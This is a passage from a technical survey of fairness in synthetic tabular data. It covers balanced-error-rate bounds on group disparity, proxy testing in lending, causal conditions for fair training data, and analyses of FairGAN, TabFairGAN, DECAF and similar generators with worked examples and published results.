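Any yes-or-no decision h that uses only X also works as a guess at S. Guess "group 1" for everyone the classifier approves and "group 0" for everyone it refuses. Let a be the approval rate of group 0 and b that of group 1. The guess is wrong about the refused members of group 1, a share 1 − b, and about the approved members of group 0, a share a. So

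BER = (1 − b + a) / 2, and therefore b − a = 1 − 2 × BER

This holds for every classifier, so the one with the lowest BER has the largest gap:

largest possible gap = 1 − 2 × (lowest possible BER)

At the bank that ignores postcodes, 80% of one group and 20% of the other again live in postcode A, so guessing the group from the postcode misclassifies 20% of each group. The balanced error rate (BER) is therefore 0.2, and no rule based on postcode can produce a gap between the groups larger than 0.6. The lender's cut-off of 0.5 produced exactly that gap.

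The same quantity follows directly from the two groups' distributions, as del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, proved. They showed that the lowest BER is ½(1 − d), where d is the total variation distance:

d = ½ Σₓ |P(x | S = 1) − P(x | S = 0)|

This distance is 0 when the groups have the same distribution of features and 1 when their features never overlap. For the postcodes it is ½(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. With a few categorical columns, an auditor can calculate d by counting. With many columns, most combinations are too rare to count, so the auditor has to estimate d with a classifier.

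### The four-fifths rule as a threshold

Feldman and colleagues used the same trick to connect the BER to the four-fifths rule. A selection process fails the rule when a/b is 0.8 or less, that is, when b is at least 1.25a. Put that into the formula for the BER, and the decision, read as a guess at S, has a BER of at most ½ − a/8. Their theorem, with β for the disadvantaged group's selection rate, is that a dataset admits disparate impact if and only if some classifier can predict S from X with

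BER ≤ ½ − β/8

The substitution proves one direction, and reversing it proves the other. A classifier that predicts S well can be used to make the decisions, by approving everyone it assigns to group 1.

A decision that selects 4% of one group and 8% of the other fails the four-fifths rule. Used as a guess at the protected attribute S, it has a balanced error rate (BER) of 0.48, below the threshold of 0.495 for β = 0.04. A decision with selection rates of 80% and 95% passes the rule, and its BER of 0.425 is above the threshold of 0.4 for β = 0.8.

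Feldman and colleagues estimate β, the disadvantaged group's selection rate, from the dataset, whereas del Barrio and colleagues restate the theorem with the selection rate of the particular classifier. A certificate based on one value of β does not cover a classifier that selects a smaller share of that group. If d is the largest possible gap between the two groups' selection rates, a classifier is sure to pass the four-fifths rule only when β is greater than 4d. A table with a BER of 0.49 has a largest gap of 0.02, so a lender using it is sure to pass if it approves more than 8% of the disadvantaged group, but could fail if it approves only 1%.

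Feldman and colleagues point out that the bound becomes uninformative as β approaches 0, and that a company could exploit this by interviewing many members of the protected group whom it does not intend to hire. This would lower the group's selection rate and make discrimination harder to detect.

To certify a dataset, they train a support vector machine to predict S, weighting its errors so that both groups count equally, and compare its BER with the threshold. If β is uncertain, they use the lowest plausible value, which gives the strictest threshold. They tried the procedure on Adult, on German credit records, and on the exam results of 118 firefighters from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case about promotions. For each dataset they tested the original and 20 versions altered to weaken the link with S. Apart from a few results very close to the line, no version above the BER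 threshold gave a selection ratio below 0.8 with any of three classifiers. For every version below the threshold, at least one classifier had a ratio close to 0.8 or lower.

### Reading published figures

On the real Adult data, Xu and Zhang predicted sex from the other columns with a balanced error rate (BER) of 0.154. A classifier that never sees the sex column could therefore approve men and women at rates 0.69 apart. Their income classifiers had a gap of about 0.18, because the features that best predict sex are not the ones that best predict income. The BER gives the largest possible gap over all uses of the columns, which suits a publisher who does not know what users will predict.

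FairGAN, a generator designed to remove the dependence on S, produced a table with a BER of 0.386, which corresponds to a largest gap of 0.23. That is a real improvement, but the table does not qualify for a certificate. Ceccon and colleagues put the share of women with high incomes in Adult at 0.114, which gives a threshold of 0.486, above the table's BER. The table would also fail at any other selection rate β, because a BER of 0.386 is below the threshold whenever β is less than about 0.91. Here β cannot exceed 0.77, since the other group's rate is 0.23 higher and cannot exceed 1.

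The BER also describes only the population whose records the auditor tested. FairGAN's figure comes from synthetic rows, so it bounds the gap only among synthetic people. Among real people, the same columns still predict sex with a BER of 0.154 or lower.

### Weak predictors

A low BER proves that the table reveals S, but a high BER may mean either that the table does not reveal S or that the auditor's classifier was poor. Xu and Zhang obtained the BER of 0.386 with a linear support vector machine, and a more flexible classifier might have achieved a lower one.

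Researchers have met this problem repeatedly in work on *fair representations*, recoded versions of X that should keep what is useful and hide S. A common method trains the recoding against an adversary, a second network that tries to recover S. *Fair Normalizing Flows* (2021) repeated such training 100 times on artificial data with different random starting points, and it rarely hid S. In *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021), one kind of classifier could not predict S from one such representation until the researchers put the columns on a common scale. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) also reports that a classifier trained afterwards recovered attributes that adversarial training was meant to remove.

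*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warned auditors and regulators that users with more powerful models might recover what weaker models had missed, which is a problem for anyone who certifies data once and then releases it. Feldman and colleagues are more hopeful, because better classifiers also make the test more sensitive. An auditor should try several flexible classifiers, rescale the columns, and measure the balanced error rate (BER) on rows that the classifiers did not see in training, because a flexible classifier can memorise its training rows and make the BER look too low.

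### Combinations that single columns do not show

Suppose a table records two fair coin flips for each person, and S = 1 exactly when the two coins differ.

| First coin | Second coin | S | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | 0 | 25% |
| heads | tails | 1 | 25% |
| tails | heads | 1 | 25% |
| tails | tails | 0 | 25% |

Half of the people whose first coin shows heads belong to group 1, as do half of those whose first coin shows tails, and the same is true of the second coin. An auditor who checked only the correlation of each column with S would find that both are zero and pass the table. Yet S depends on whether the two coins match, so the columns together determine it completely. The lowest achievable BER is therefore 0, and a classifier could approve all of one group and none of the other.

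Linear models have the same weakness. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, would give both coins a weight of zero and guess no better than chance. Real columns rarely cancel out completely, but many interact to some degree, and a linear model will miss part of what they jointly reveal.

### When the S column is not the real one

The test requires the true value of S. In a naive table the generator has assigned Ŝ at random, so no classifier can predict it from X̂, and the BER is 0.5 however much the features reveal about real people. Xu and Zhang therefore did not calculate a BER for their two naive generators. A naive table made from the loan file in the first section would have a BER of 0.5, although the postcode area predicts the real group with a BER of 0.2.

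Hyrup, Panagiotou and colleagues (2025) added a check against this mistake in *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy*. They train a classifier to infer each synthetic record's group from its features, sort the records into two clusters of similar rows, and measure whether the inferred groups are spread evenly over the clusters. If they are not, the features still reveal the group pattern, whatever the Ŝ column contains. They compared several generators with the real data, averaging over four census datasets. The BER rose by 49% for FLDGM and 7% for TabFairGAN, an apparent improvement, but the cluster measure worsened by 66% and 9%. Hyrup and colleagues suspect that random assignment of the groups explains at least part of the apparent gain. Their evidence on FLDGM is weaker because they could not reproduce its published results.

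A publisher who holds the real records can avoid the problem by training the predictor on real X and real S. If the synthetic table keeps the real distribution of X, the resulting BER also measures how well the table's columns would identify the groups among real people. Users who receive only the naive table cannot run this test, so the publisher has to run it before release.

Testing a classifier on synthetic rows can understate the gap in its decisions, even when the generator keeps the true link with S. Linear classifiers trained on tables from Xu and Zhang's ordinary GAN had a gap of 0.134 on synthetic rows and 0.171 on real people.

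### Other measures of dependence

Statisticians have several other ways to measure how far X and S depend on each other. *Mutual information* is the average reduction in uncertainty about S from knowing X, in bits:

I(X; S) = Σ P(x, s) log₂ [P(x, s) / (P(x) P(s))]

The mutual information between X and S is zero only when they are independent, in which case no classifier that uses only X can produce a gap between the groups. A small value can still allow a gap. If the groups were equally large, and 56% of group 1 and 44% of group 0 lived in postcode A, the mutual information would be about 0.01 bits, but a lender that approved everyone in A and no one else would create a gap of 0.12 in approval rates.

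*Cramér's V* measures the association between two categorical columns on a scale from 0 to 1. It is calculated from the chi-squared statistic, which compares the observed counts with those expected if the columns were independent. When S has two values, V² is the share of the variance in S that X explains, which is the R in the omitted-variable formula.

The table applies these measures, and the AUC for predicting S, to the postcode example and to the two coins.

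| Measure | Postcode, equal groups | Postcode, group 1 is 10% | One coin | Both coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest BER | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Largest gap | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |
| AUC for predicting S | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Cramér's V | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0 | 1 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |

Cramér's V and mutual information fall when one group is small, even though a classifier could treat the groups just as differently. They are therefore better for comparing columns within one table than for comparing protected attributes whose group sizes differ.

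The *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) handles many columns at once, including numerical ones. It compares every pair of records and asks whether those with similar features also tend to belong to the same group. For n records,

HSIC = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

where K holds the similarities in X, L holds the similarities in S, H subtracts the averages, and tr adds up the diagonal entries of the product. The answer depends on the definition of similarity. A linear one detects only linear relationships and gives zero for the two coins. A bell-curve function of the distance between records detects dependence of any shape, given enough data. HSIC is convenient for training a generator because small changes in the data change it smoothly, and Hyrup and colleagues use a rescaled version for that purpose. But its value does not translate into a gap in approval rates, as the BER does.

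### How lenders and insurers test

Companies mostly examine columns one by one. Sharma (2026), an employee of the lender Upstart, reports in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* that lenders combine human judgement with improvised statistics, look for features that correlate highly with a protected attribute, and often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables. Regulators have given them no concrete metric. Ceccon and colleagues make a similar complaint about European rules, which require providers of high-risk AI systems to look for bias but do not specify how.

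Sharma objects that correlation and mutual information average over everybody. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 20 members of group 1 but nobody in group 0 belong to a certain club. Club membership has a BER of 0.49 as a predictor of the group and would be negligible by almost any average. But a lender that refused club members would be refusing 20 people on a criterion that only their group can meet.

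Sharma therefore looks at the most revealing part of a feature. The test divides its values into regions, calculates the share of people in each region who belong to the group, and flags the feature if the largest share reaches a threshold T. A fixed threshold would be unfair to small groups. To reach a share of 95%, a region must be 19 times as common among members as among non-members if the group is half the population, but about 614 times as common if the group is 3%. Sharma fixes that multiple, B, and derives the threshold from the group's share of the population, π:

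T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population and 37% for a group that makes up 3%. Regions must not be too small, because the share in a region with a single record is always 0 or 100%.

Each lender chooses B and so decides how strict its own test is. Sharma suggests using features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points. The four-fifths rule would imply a far stricter value. A company that selected only people from one region would select members B times as often as non-members, so B = 1.25 is enough to break the rule.

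Sharma's test checks one feature at a time, so it would pass both coins. An auditor could extend it by training a classifier to predict S from all the columns, then testing the classifier's score as a feature.

Many companies do not know their customers' race and have to estimate it. A standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses a person's surname and address to calculate the probability that they belong to each racial group. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) cites a 2014 white paper in which the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau assessed the approach. The approach has since spread to insurance. The Casualty Actuarial Society's handbook for actuaries, *Practical Application of Bias Measurement and Mitigation Techniques in Insurance Pricing* (2025), covers both the estimation of protected class and simple fairness tests.

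Testing against estimated groups can understate or overstate how strongly a column acts as a proxy. Sharma shows that estimated probabilities pull each region's share towards the population average, so a true proxy can fall below the threshold unless the auditor lowers it. The test overstates a proxy when the group estimate uses the column being tested. If an auditor of the loan file assigned every northerner to group 1 and every southerner to group 0, the postcode area would predict the estimated group perfectly, with a BER of 0 instead of 0.2.

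Estimates of the disparity between groups can also be wrong. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) audited income differences in the Adult dataset as if the protected attribute were unknown, estimating it from columns such as occupation and family relationship. For the best-identified comparison between groups, the estimated disparity was 0.034 and the true value was 0.028. For two poorly identified comparisons, the estimates were far from the true values.

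## If a synthetic table shows no dependence on the protected attribute, will a classifier trained on it be fair?

In general, the classifier will not be fair, because it is used on real people, whose features still differ by group. *Synthetic Data* (2022), an overview of the field, contrasts fairness with privacy. If a synthetic table protects the privacy of the people in the original records, a classifier trained on it does too. Fairness does not carry over in the same way, because a classifier is fair or unfair only with respect to some distribution of features, and real features do not follow the table's distribution.

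### The most faithful independent table

Write P for the distribution of the real population and P′ for the table's. Suppose a publisher insists that X and Y together be independent of S in the table, and otherwise wants the table to be as faithful as possible. A standard measure of the distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D(P‖P′) = Σ P(x, y, s) log₂ [P(x, y, s) / P′(x, y, s)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over the real records, of the logarithm of the ratio between a record's real probability and its probability in the synthetic table. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows when records that are common in reality are rare in the table. Generators fitted by maximum likelihood, a standard method, minimise this quantity.

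Independence means that P′(x, y, s) = P′(x, y) P′(s). Substitute this, multiply and divide by P(x, y) P(s) inside the logarithm, and the divergence splits into three parts:

D(P‖P′) = I(S; X, Y) + D(P(x, y)‖P′(x, y)) + D(P(s)‖P′(s))

The first part is the mutual information between S and the pair (X, Y) in the real data, which is the same for every table. The other two parts are divergences, so they cannot be negative, and both are zero only if the table matches the real joint distribution of X and Y and the real proportions of the groups. The closest independent table is therefore the naive table, at a distance of I(S; X, Y).

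For the bank whose staff ignore postcodes, that distance is 0.355 bits. A table in which half the people in each postcode get a loan, whatever their group, has a distance of 0.397 bits. It would be harmless, because a classifier trained on it would give everybody the same score. Both tables satisfy the independence constraint, but a publisher who picks the more faithful one will pass on the discrimination.

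For this bank, which has two equal groups, the closest independent table is different under each of three measures of distance. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ordinary GANs minimise and which compares each distribution with the average of the two. The third swaps P and P′ in the Kullback–Leibler formula.

| Measure of distance | Score in A | Score in B | Gap in average scores | Gap when approving above 0.5 |
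|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.620 | 0.380 | 0.144 | 0.60 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.577 | 0.423 | 0.093 | 0.60 |
| Reversed Kullback–Leibler | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is zero because the invented numbers are symmetric. With the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the link between postcode and loan weakens but remains, and a lender with a cut-off of 0.5 still approves everybody in A and nobody in B.

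This bears on FairGAN, the generator that Xu and Zhang designed to do better than their naive ones. Against the best possible discriminators, its training minimises a constant plus

2 JSD(real data, table) + 2λ JSD(table's group 1, table's group 0)

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence and λ is the weight of the fairness penalty. The two terms cannot both be zero if the real groups differ. With the weight of 1 that Xu and Zhang used, some dependence on Ŝ remained. If the weight grew without limit, the generator would arrive at the closest independent table in the Jensen–Shannon sense, which for this bank is the middle row.

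Xu and Zhang argue that generated features independent of Ŝ are also independent of the real S, so a classifier trained on them can achieve parity on real people. The objective does not support that conclusion, because neither of its terms measures what decisions such a classifier would make about real applicants, whose features still depend on their group. In their bell-curve example, the real groups centre on 1 and 3, while FairGAN gave each synthetic group a single hump, with similar centres for both. If those humps lie between the real ones, the table contains few records like those of most real people, and its independence does not determine how a classifier will extrapolate to them.

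On Adult, FairGAN reduced the real-population gap to 0.046 for the linear classifier, 0.053 for the curved one and 0.075 for the decision tree, compared with 0.15 to 0.16 for the naive generators. The standard deviations were almost as large as the gaps. When van Breugel and colleagues ran FairGAN on Adult, they found a gap of 0.097. On their small credit dataset the gap was 0.510, about the same as for ordinary generators that kept the ethnicity column. However, their plots over a range of bias strengths show FairGAN performing much like their own method. FairGAN did reduce the gap on Adult, but this is an experimental result, and the theory does not guarantee it for other datasets.

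### Equal outcome rates

Many methods aim only for equal rates of positive outcomes across groups in the table. *Privacy-Preserving Fair Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) counts a synthetic dataset as fair if the groups receive the favourable outcome equally often. *TABFAIRGDT* (2025) likewise requires the outcome in fair data to be independent of the protected attribute. This condition is weaker than requiring the features X and the outcome Y to be jointly independent of the protected attribute, since the features may still depend on the group.

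Suppose a publisher produces the following table for two groups of 500 applicants. As in the real population, 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 live in postcode A.

| Postcode | Group 1, approved | Group 0, approved | Both groups, approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 224 of 400 (0.56) | 74 of 100 (0.74) | 298 of 500 (0.596) |
| B | 26 of 100 (0.26) | 176 of 400 (0.44) | 202 of 500 (0.404) |
| Both | 250 of 500 (0.50) | 250 of 500 (0.50) | 500 of 1,000 (0.50) |

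The two groups have the same approval rate in the table because two effects cancel. Within each group, living in postcode A raises the approval rate by 0.30, which favours group 1 because a larger share of its members live there. Within each postcode, group 0's approval rate is 0.18 higher than group 1's.

A classifier given only the postcode learns the values in the right-hand column. It scores applicants from A at 0.596 and applicants from B at 0.404, so the average scores of the real groups differ by 0.115. A lender that approves everyone above 0.5 approves 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, a gap of 0.60, which is as large as the gap from the naive table. A test on synthetic rows would reveal the problem here, though not with the naive table, because this table keeps the real link between postcode and group. A publisher who checked only the outcome column would miss it.

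If the classifier also receives the group as an input, the two groups' average scores are equal, at 0.50. It does this by scoring an applicant from A at 0.56 if she belongs to group 1 and at 0.74 if she belongs to group 0. Approving everyone above 0.5 still accepts all of A and none of B, so the gap is again 0.60. Equal outcome rates in a table therefore guarantee, at most, equal average scores from a classifier that is allowed to use S.

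### Fairness with respect to a real population

Van Breugel and colleagues, as already described, call a table fair with respect to a population if the optimal predictor trained on it treats that population fairly. For demographic parity in the real population P, with f* as the optimal predictor of Y trained on P′, this means

P(f*(X) = 1 | S = 1) = P(f*(X) = 1 | S = 0)

where both probabilities refer to real people. The definition concerns the optimal predictor because the publisher cannot supervise users, who may care about nothing but accuracy. Abroshan, Elliott and Khalili (2024), in *Imposing Fairness Constraints in Synthetic Data Generation*, give a similar reason. A user can always ignore the data and accept only men, so the most that a publisher can do is to make the accurate classifier a fair one.

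The *Markov boundary* of Y is the smallest set of columns that makes all the others useless for predicting Y. A causal graph has arrows from causes to effects, and two columns are separated in it if no path between them can carry dependence. Van Breugel and colleagues proved that a table achieves demographic parity in the real population if every column in the table's Markov boundary of Y is separated from S in the real population's causal graph. The columns needed to predict Y in the table are then independent of S in the real population.

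The optimal predictor depends only on the columns in the Markov boundary. If those columns are independent of S among real people, so is any function of them, including the predictor.

Abroshan and colleagues call the published proof incomplete because it uses the real P(Y | X) as the predictor instead of the table's P′(Y | X), without justifying why the two should agree once the generator has altered the data. They are right that the two generally disagree, but the conclusion does not require agreement, because the predictor learned from P′ still uses only columns that are independent of S, provided that the table covers the feature values of real people.

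The condition gives the right answer for the postcode examples. It fails for the naive table because postcode predicts the loan there and depends on the group in the real population. It holds for the harmless table because no column predicts the loan. It would still hold if the publisher left the true group column in that table, although postcode would then identify the group with a balanced error rate (BER) of 0.2. A classifier trained on a table that fails the BER test can therefore still be fair for one particular outcome.

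Checking separation in the graph is also safer than checking correlations one column at a time. In the example where two coins together determine S, the causal graph has an arrow from each coin to S, so neither coin is separated from S and the condition correctly fails.

Average scores are equal under a weaker condition:

Σₓ P′(Y = 1 | x) [P(x | S = 1) − P(x | S = 0)] = 0

The first factor comes from the table and the bracket from the real population. This condition lets the features depend on S as long as the differences cancel in the sum, but it does not guarantee equal approval rates. Suppose half of group 1 live in a district scored 0.8 and half in a district scored 0.2, while everyone in group 0 lives in a district scored 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, but a lender with a cut-off of 0.6 approves half of group 1 and nobody in group 0, while a cut-off of 0.4 approves half of group 1 and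 all of group 0. Under the Markov-boundary condition, the whole distribution of scores is the same in both groups, so approval rates are equal at every cut-off.

Van Breugel and colleagues show that their condition is necessary as well as sufficient if the distributions are *faithful* to their graphs, meaning that no two influences cancel exactly. When influences do cancel, a classifier can achieve parity without meeting the condition. Suppose that 20% of group 1 and 80% of group 0 belong to a credit union, regardless of postcode. In the table, the approval rate is 0.70 for members in A, 0.30 for non-members in B and 0.50 for everybody else. Postcode and membership both depend on the group, yet 16% of each group score 0.70, 68% score 0.50 and 16% score 0.30, so the classifier approves the same share of each group at every cut-off.

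That kind of parity requires the user to keep both columns. If the user drops the membership column, and the table otherwise matches the real distribution of features, the scores become 0.564 in A and 0.436 in B. Approving everyone above 0.5 brings back the gap of 0.60.

Abroshan and colleagues also object that van Breugel and colleagues' definition does not require the table to resemble the real data. In their example, S determines X, which is 0 for one group and m for the other, and Y follows a bell curve centred on X. To satisfy the definition, a generator has to make Y unrelated to X, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the real data grows without limit as m grows. A table that assigned every outcome by coin toss would also count as fair. The guarantee still holds, but a publisher has to require fidelity separately, and in this example cannot have both fairness and fidelity.

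Both conditions also depend on P(x | S), so the publisher must have the true protected attribute and know where users will deploy the classifier. *Beyond Privacy* (van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2023) points out that publishers do not always know where that will be. *Synthetic Data* treats it as an open problem whether an organisation could make a single fair dataset for all its uses.

### Guarantees from accuracy and fidelity

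Abroshan and colleagues instead define fair generation as finding the distribution P′ closest to P that satisfies a fairness condition on its own labels, such as equal outcome rates. They prove three propositions about a classifier trained on such a table, using total variation distance to measure how far the table is from the real data.

1. If the table gap is at most δ and the classifier is wrong about at most a share ε of the table's rows, its gap on those rows is at most ε [1/P′(S = 0) + 1/P′(S = 1)] + δ.
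2. If the table's distribution of X and Y is within a distance δ of the real one, the classifier is wrong about at most a share ε + 2δ of real people.
3. If the classifier's gap on the table is at most δ₁, and the table is within a distance δ₂ of the real data, its gap among real people is at most δ₁ + δ₂h, where h depends only on the sizes of the groups.

Together the bounds imply that a nearly perfect classifier, trained on a fair table that is very close to the real data, will be nearly fair to real people. Few real cases meet these premises. Classifiers on Adult get about 16% of cases wrong and a third of the people in it are women, so the first bound comes to 0.72 plus the table gap. Abroshan and colleagues acknowledge that the features may not contain enough information for an accurate classifier, and suggest proving similar results for the best possible classifier in future work.

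The third bound is looser still. From their proof,

h = 2 [(2 + p₀)/p₀² + (2 + p₁)/p₁²]

where p₀ is the smaller of group 0's shares in the real data and in the table, and p₁ is the same for group 1. For two equal groups h is 40, so the bound exceeds 1, the largest gap there can be, as soon as the table is more than 0.025 away from the real data.

On Adult, no fair table can be that close to the real one. In the real table, 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women have high incomes. Equalising these rates while keeping the real proportions of the sexes means changing at least 6.5% of the records, which is the share changed by raising the women's rate to the men's. With h at about 54, the bound is then at least 3.5, which is too large to rule anything out.

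A tighter bound holds for classifiers that use only X. The gap among real people is at most the gap on the table plus, for each group, the total variation distance between its real feature distribution and its feature distribution in the table. An independent table gives both groups the same feature distribution, so these two distances add up to at least d, the total variation distance between the real groups. On Adult, d is at least 0.69. The bound therefore weakens as the proxies get stronger, and when they are this strong, closeness to the real data cannot by itself guarantee that a classifier trained on an independent table is fair.

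### Tests on real people

*Fair Synthetic Data Does Not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models* (Eitan, Cavaglione and colleagues, 2022) tested this directly by training classifiers on tables from TabFairGAN, whose generator is penalised for unequal outcome rates, and evaluating them on real records. The tables came close to demographic parity, but the classifiers could still treat real groups unequally. This held over most of the range of penalties. With a small penalty, the tables themselves were not fair, and with a very large one, the model collapsed to the most frequent outcome, so any parity came from giving everybody the same answer.

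A classifier can look fairer on synthetic test rows than on real ones even when nobody has tried to make the table fair, as happened with Xu and Zhang's ordinary GAN on Adult. *An Analysis of the Deployment of Models* (2021) examined two methods for making private synthetic data and also found that classifiers trained on the synthetic tables were usually less fair on real test data than on synthetic test data.

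Tiwald, Ebert and Soukup (2021) report the most favourable results in *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data*. Two of the three worked for MOSTLY AI, a synthetic data company. The team added a penalty for unequal outcome rates to an existing generator and produced 50 synthetic versions of Adult. The ratio of women's to men's rates of high income rose from 0.33 to 0.88, above the four-fifths threshold.

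To test whether proxies could bring the disparity back, Tiwald and colleagues added a column to the data that had the value 1 for 90% of women and 10% of men. In the synthetic tables, this column remained strongly correlated with sex, but its correlation with income fell sharply. They concluded that the method also accounts for hidden proxies.

The planted column was an easy case. Its values depended only on sex, so removing the link between sex and income also removed the column's link with income. Real proxies such as occupation are also related to income within each sex. The postcode in the second example is a proxy of this kind, and equal outcome rates left its effect in place. Tiwald and colleagues report that their generator preserved the correlations between all the other pairs of columns, as a publisher would expect in a table like that one.

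They also trained logistic regressions on the fair tables and tested them on real people. Men's and women's scores were largely similar, and the AUC fell only from 0.912 to 0.883. But the classifiers predicted income from every other column, including sex, so they could correct for the proxies by scoring men and women differently. The test doesn't show what happens when a lender leaves sex out.

*Strong statistical parity through fair synthetic data*, a later paper from the same company, equalises the whole distribution of predicted probabilities between groups and reports fair predictions at every cut-off, even on the biased original data. But if the generator calculates those probabilities using sex as an input, a classifier that doesn't use sex could still lose the parity.

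Abroshan and colleagues measured how much a classifier can depend on this correction. They trained a generator on Adult with a penalty for outcomes that sex helps to predict, fitted logistic regressions to its synthetic tables, and tested the regressions on 2,000 real records. They also measured how much the average score moved when they changed only a person's recorded sex.

| Generator | AUC | Gap among real people | Change in score when only sex changes |
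|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty 0 | 0.848 | 0.182 | 0.076 |
| Penalty 0.001 | 0.846 | 0.098 | 0.021 |
| Penalty 0.003 | 0.836 | 0.049 | 0.092 |
| Penalty 0.005 | 0.833 | 0.022 | 0.153 |
| Penalty 0.009 | 0.827 | 0.025 | 0.217 |
| FairGAN | 0.774 | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| DECAF, full parity | 0.687 | 0.011 | 0.003 |

As the penalty grows, the gap nearly disappears, while the direct effect of sex first shrinks and then rises to almost three times its original size. The figures are absolute values, so they don't show the effect's direction, but the pattern suggests that it switched from favouring men to offsetting the advantage that the other columns give them. A lender that is not allowed to use sex could not make that correction.

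When DECAF is set to satisfy the Markov-boundary condition, it cuts the links between income and the columns that depend on sex, so classifiers trained on its data reach parity and make almost no direct use of sex. They are also much less accurate. On Adult, the condition rules out sex, occupation, education, work class, weekly hours, marital status and family relationship as predictors.

*FairDiffuseVQVAE* (Nagesh, Bagheri and Rahmani, 2026) presents a diffusion model that draws the protected attribute at random, with equal chances for both groups, then generates the rest of the record to match. The draw changes only how many rows each group gets, so it does not enforce demographic parity, although the paper states that it does so by construction. If a bank approves 70% of one group and 30% of the other, a table with equal numbers from each still has those two rates.

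Their results on real people support this. They report the ratio of the lower group's positive prediction rate to the higher group's, so 1 is parity. Besides Adult and COMPAS, they used Bank, a marketing dataset in which the protected attribute is being under 25. The figures for other generators come from a 2025 benchmark by Yang and colleagues. TabSyn has no fairness mechanism, and FairTGAN has a fairness penalty.

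| Training data | Ratio, Adult | Ratio, Bank | Ratio, COMPAS | AUC, Adult | AUC, Bank | AUC, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 0.309 | 0.402 | 0.675 | – | – | – |
| TabSyn | 0.281 | 0.336 | 0.697 | 0.911 | 0.919 | 0.749 |
| FairTGAN | 0.554 | 0.338 | 0.448 | 0.881 | 0.863 | 0.705 |
| FairDiffuseVQVAE | 0.533 | 0.687 | 0.885 | 0.826 | 0.689 | 0.609 |

FairTGAN's penalty helped on Adult, but on Bank and COMPAS, classifiers trained on its data were less fair than those trained on real records. Nagesh and colleagues also list FairTabDDPM, another generator with a penalty. Its ratios on Bank and COMPAS match those of the unconstrained TabDDPM to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error, so they are poor evidence for or against the penalty.

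FairDiffuseVQVAE passes the four-fifths threshold only on COMPAS, where its AUC of 0.609 is not far above chance. Its ratios varied widely over three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.236 on Bank. Nagesh and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to fairness, arguing that classifiers can no longer use the features' link with the protected attribute. Poor copying of the real data is at least as likely an explanation, since a classifier that has learned little about the outcome has little basis for treating the groups differently.

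## How can a generator be trained to remove the dependence?

A generator copies the dependence on S because its training rewards it for matching the real records. Researchers counter this by adding a term to the training loss that grows with the dependence. The term's weight, λ, sets how much realism the publisher will give up to reduce the dependence.

The methods differ mainly in which columns the extra term covers. Some make only the outcome Y independent of S, and others try to make X and Y together independent of S. All of them need the true S of every real person in the training data, so a bank that has never recorded ethnicity would have to estimate it first.

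### FairGAN: a second discriminator

Xu, Yuan, Zhang and Wu designed FairGAN to make X and Y together independent of S. It has one generator and two discriminators, and each round of training has four steps.

1. The program draws a group s in the real proportions and passes it to the generator with some random noise. The generator produces a row (x̂, ŷ) for that group.
2. The first discriminator, D₁, receives real and synthetic rows with their group labels and estimates the probability that each row is real.
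3. The second discriminator, D₂, receives only synthetic rows, without the labels, and guesses which group each row was made for.
4. The program adjusts the generator so that both discriminators make more mistakes.

A GAN learns by making small changes to its output, but a category such as an occupation cannot change by a small amount. Xu and colleagues therefore train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which the first compresses a row into a list of numbers and the second rebuilds the row from that list. FairGAN's generator then produces new lists of this kind, and the second network turns each one into a row.

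The generator minimises V₁ + λV₂, and the discriminators maximise it. V₂ is the objective that D₂ has in NaïveFairGAN-II, and V₁ is an ordinary GAN's objective, except that D₁ also sees the group:

V₁ = E_real[log D₁(x, y, s)] + E_synthetic[log(1 − D₁(x, y, s))]

The best possible D₂ outputs P_G(x, y | S = 1) / [P_G(x, y | S = 1) + P_G(x, y | S = 0)], where P_G is the distribution of generated rows. With the best possible D₁ and D₂, the generator's loss becomes a constant plus the two Jensen–Shannon terms given in the previous section. The first measures the distance between the real data and the synthetic table, and is zero only if each synthetic group matches the corresponding real group. The second, weighted by λ, measures the distance between the two synthetic groups, and is zero only if they match each other. Both terms can therefore be zero only if the real groups are identical.

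The weight λ therefore sets a compromise. For the bank whose staff ignore postcodes, perfect training with λ = 1 would change the approval rates from 70% for group 1 and 30% for group 0 in the real records to 54% and 46%. The share of each group living in postcode A would change from 80% and 20% to 56% and 44%. The synthetic table would look much fairer, but postcode would still predict the loan, with a score of about 0.58 in A and 0.42 in B. A lender who approved everyone scoring above 0.5 would still approve 80% of the real people in group 1 and 20% of those in group 0.

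On Adult, Xu and colleagues trained FairGAN for 2,000 passes without D₂ and 2,000 more with it, using λ = 1. The gap between men and women in the generated table averaged 0.041. On real people, the linear classifier's gap was 0.046 (standard deviation 0.042), against 0.171 for an ordinary GAN. The classifier labelled 82.2% of real people correctly, against 83.6% for the ordinary GAN. Raising λ from 0 to 2 reduced the classifier's gap and slightly lowered its accuracy.

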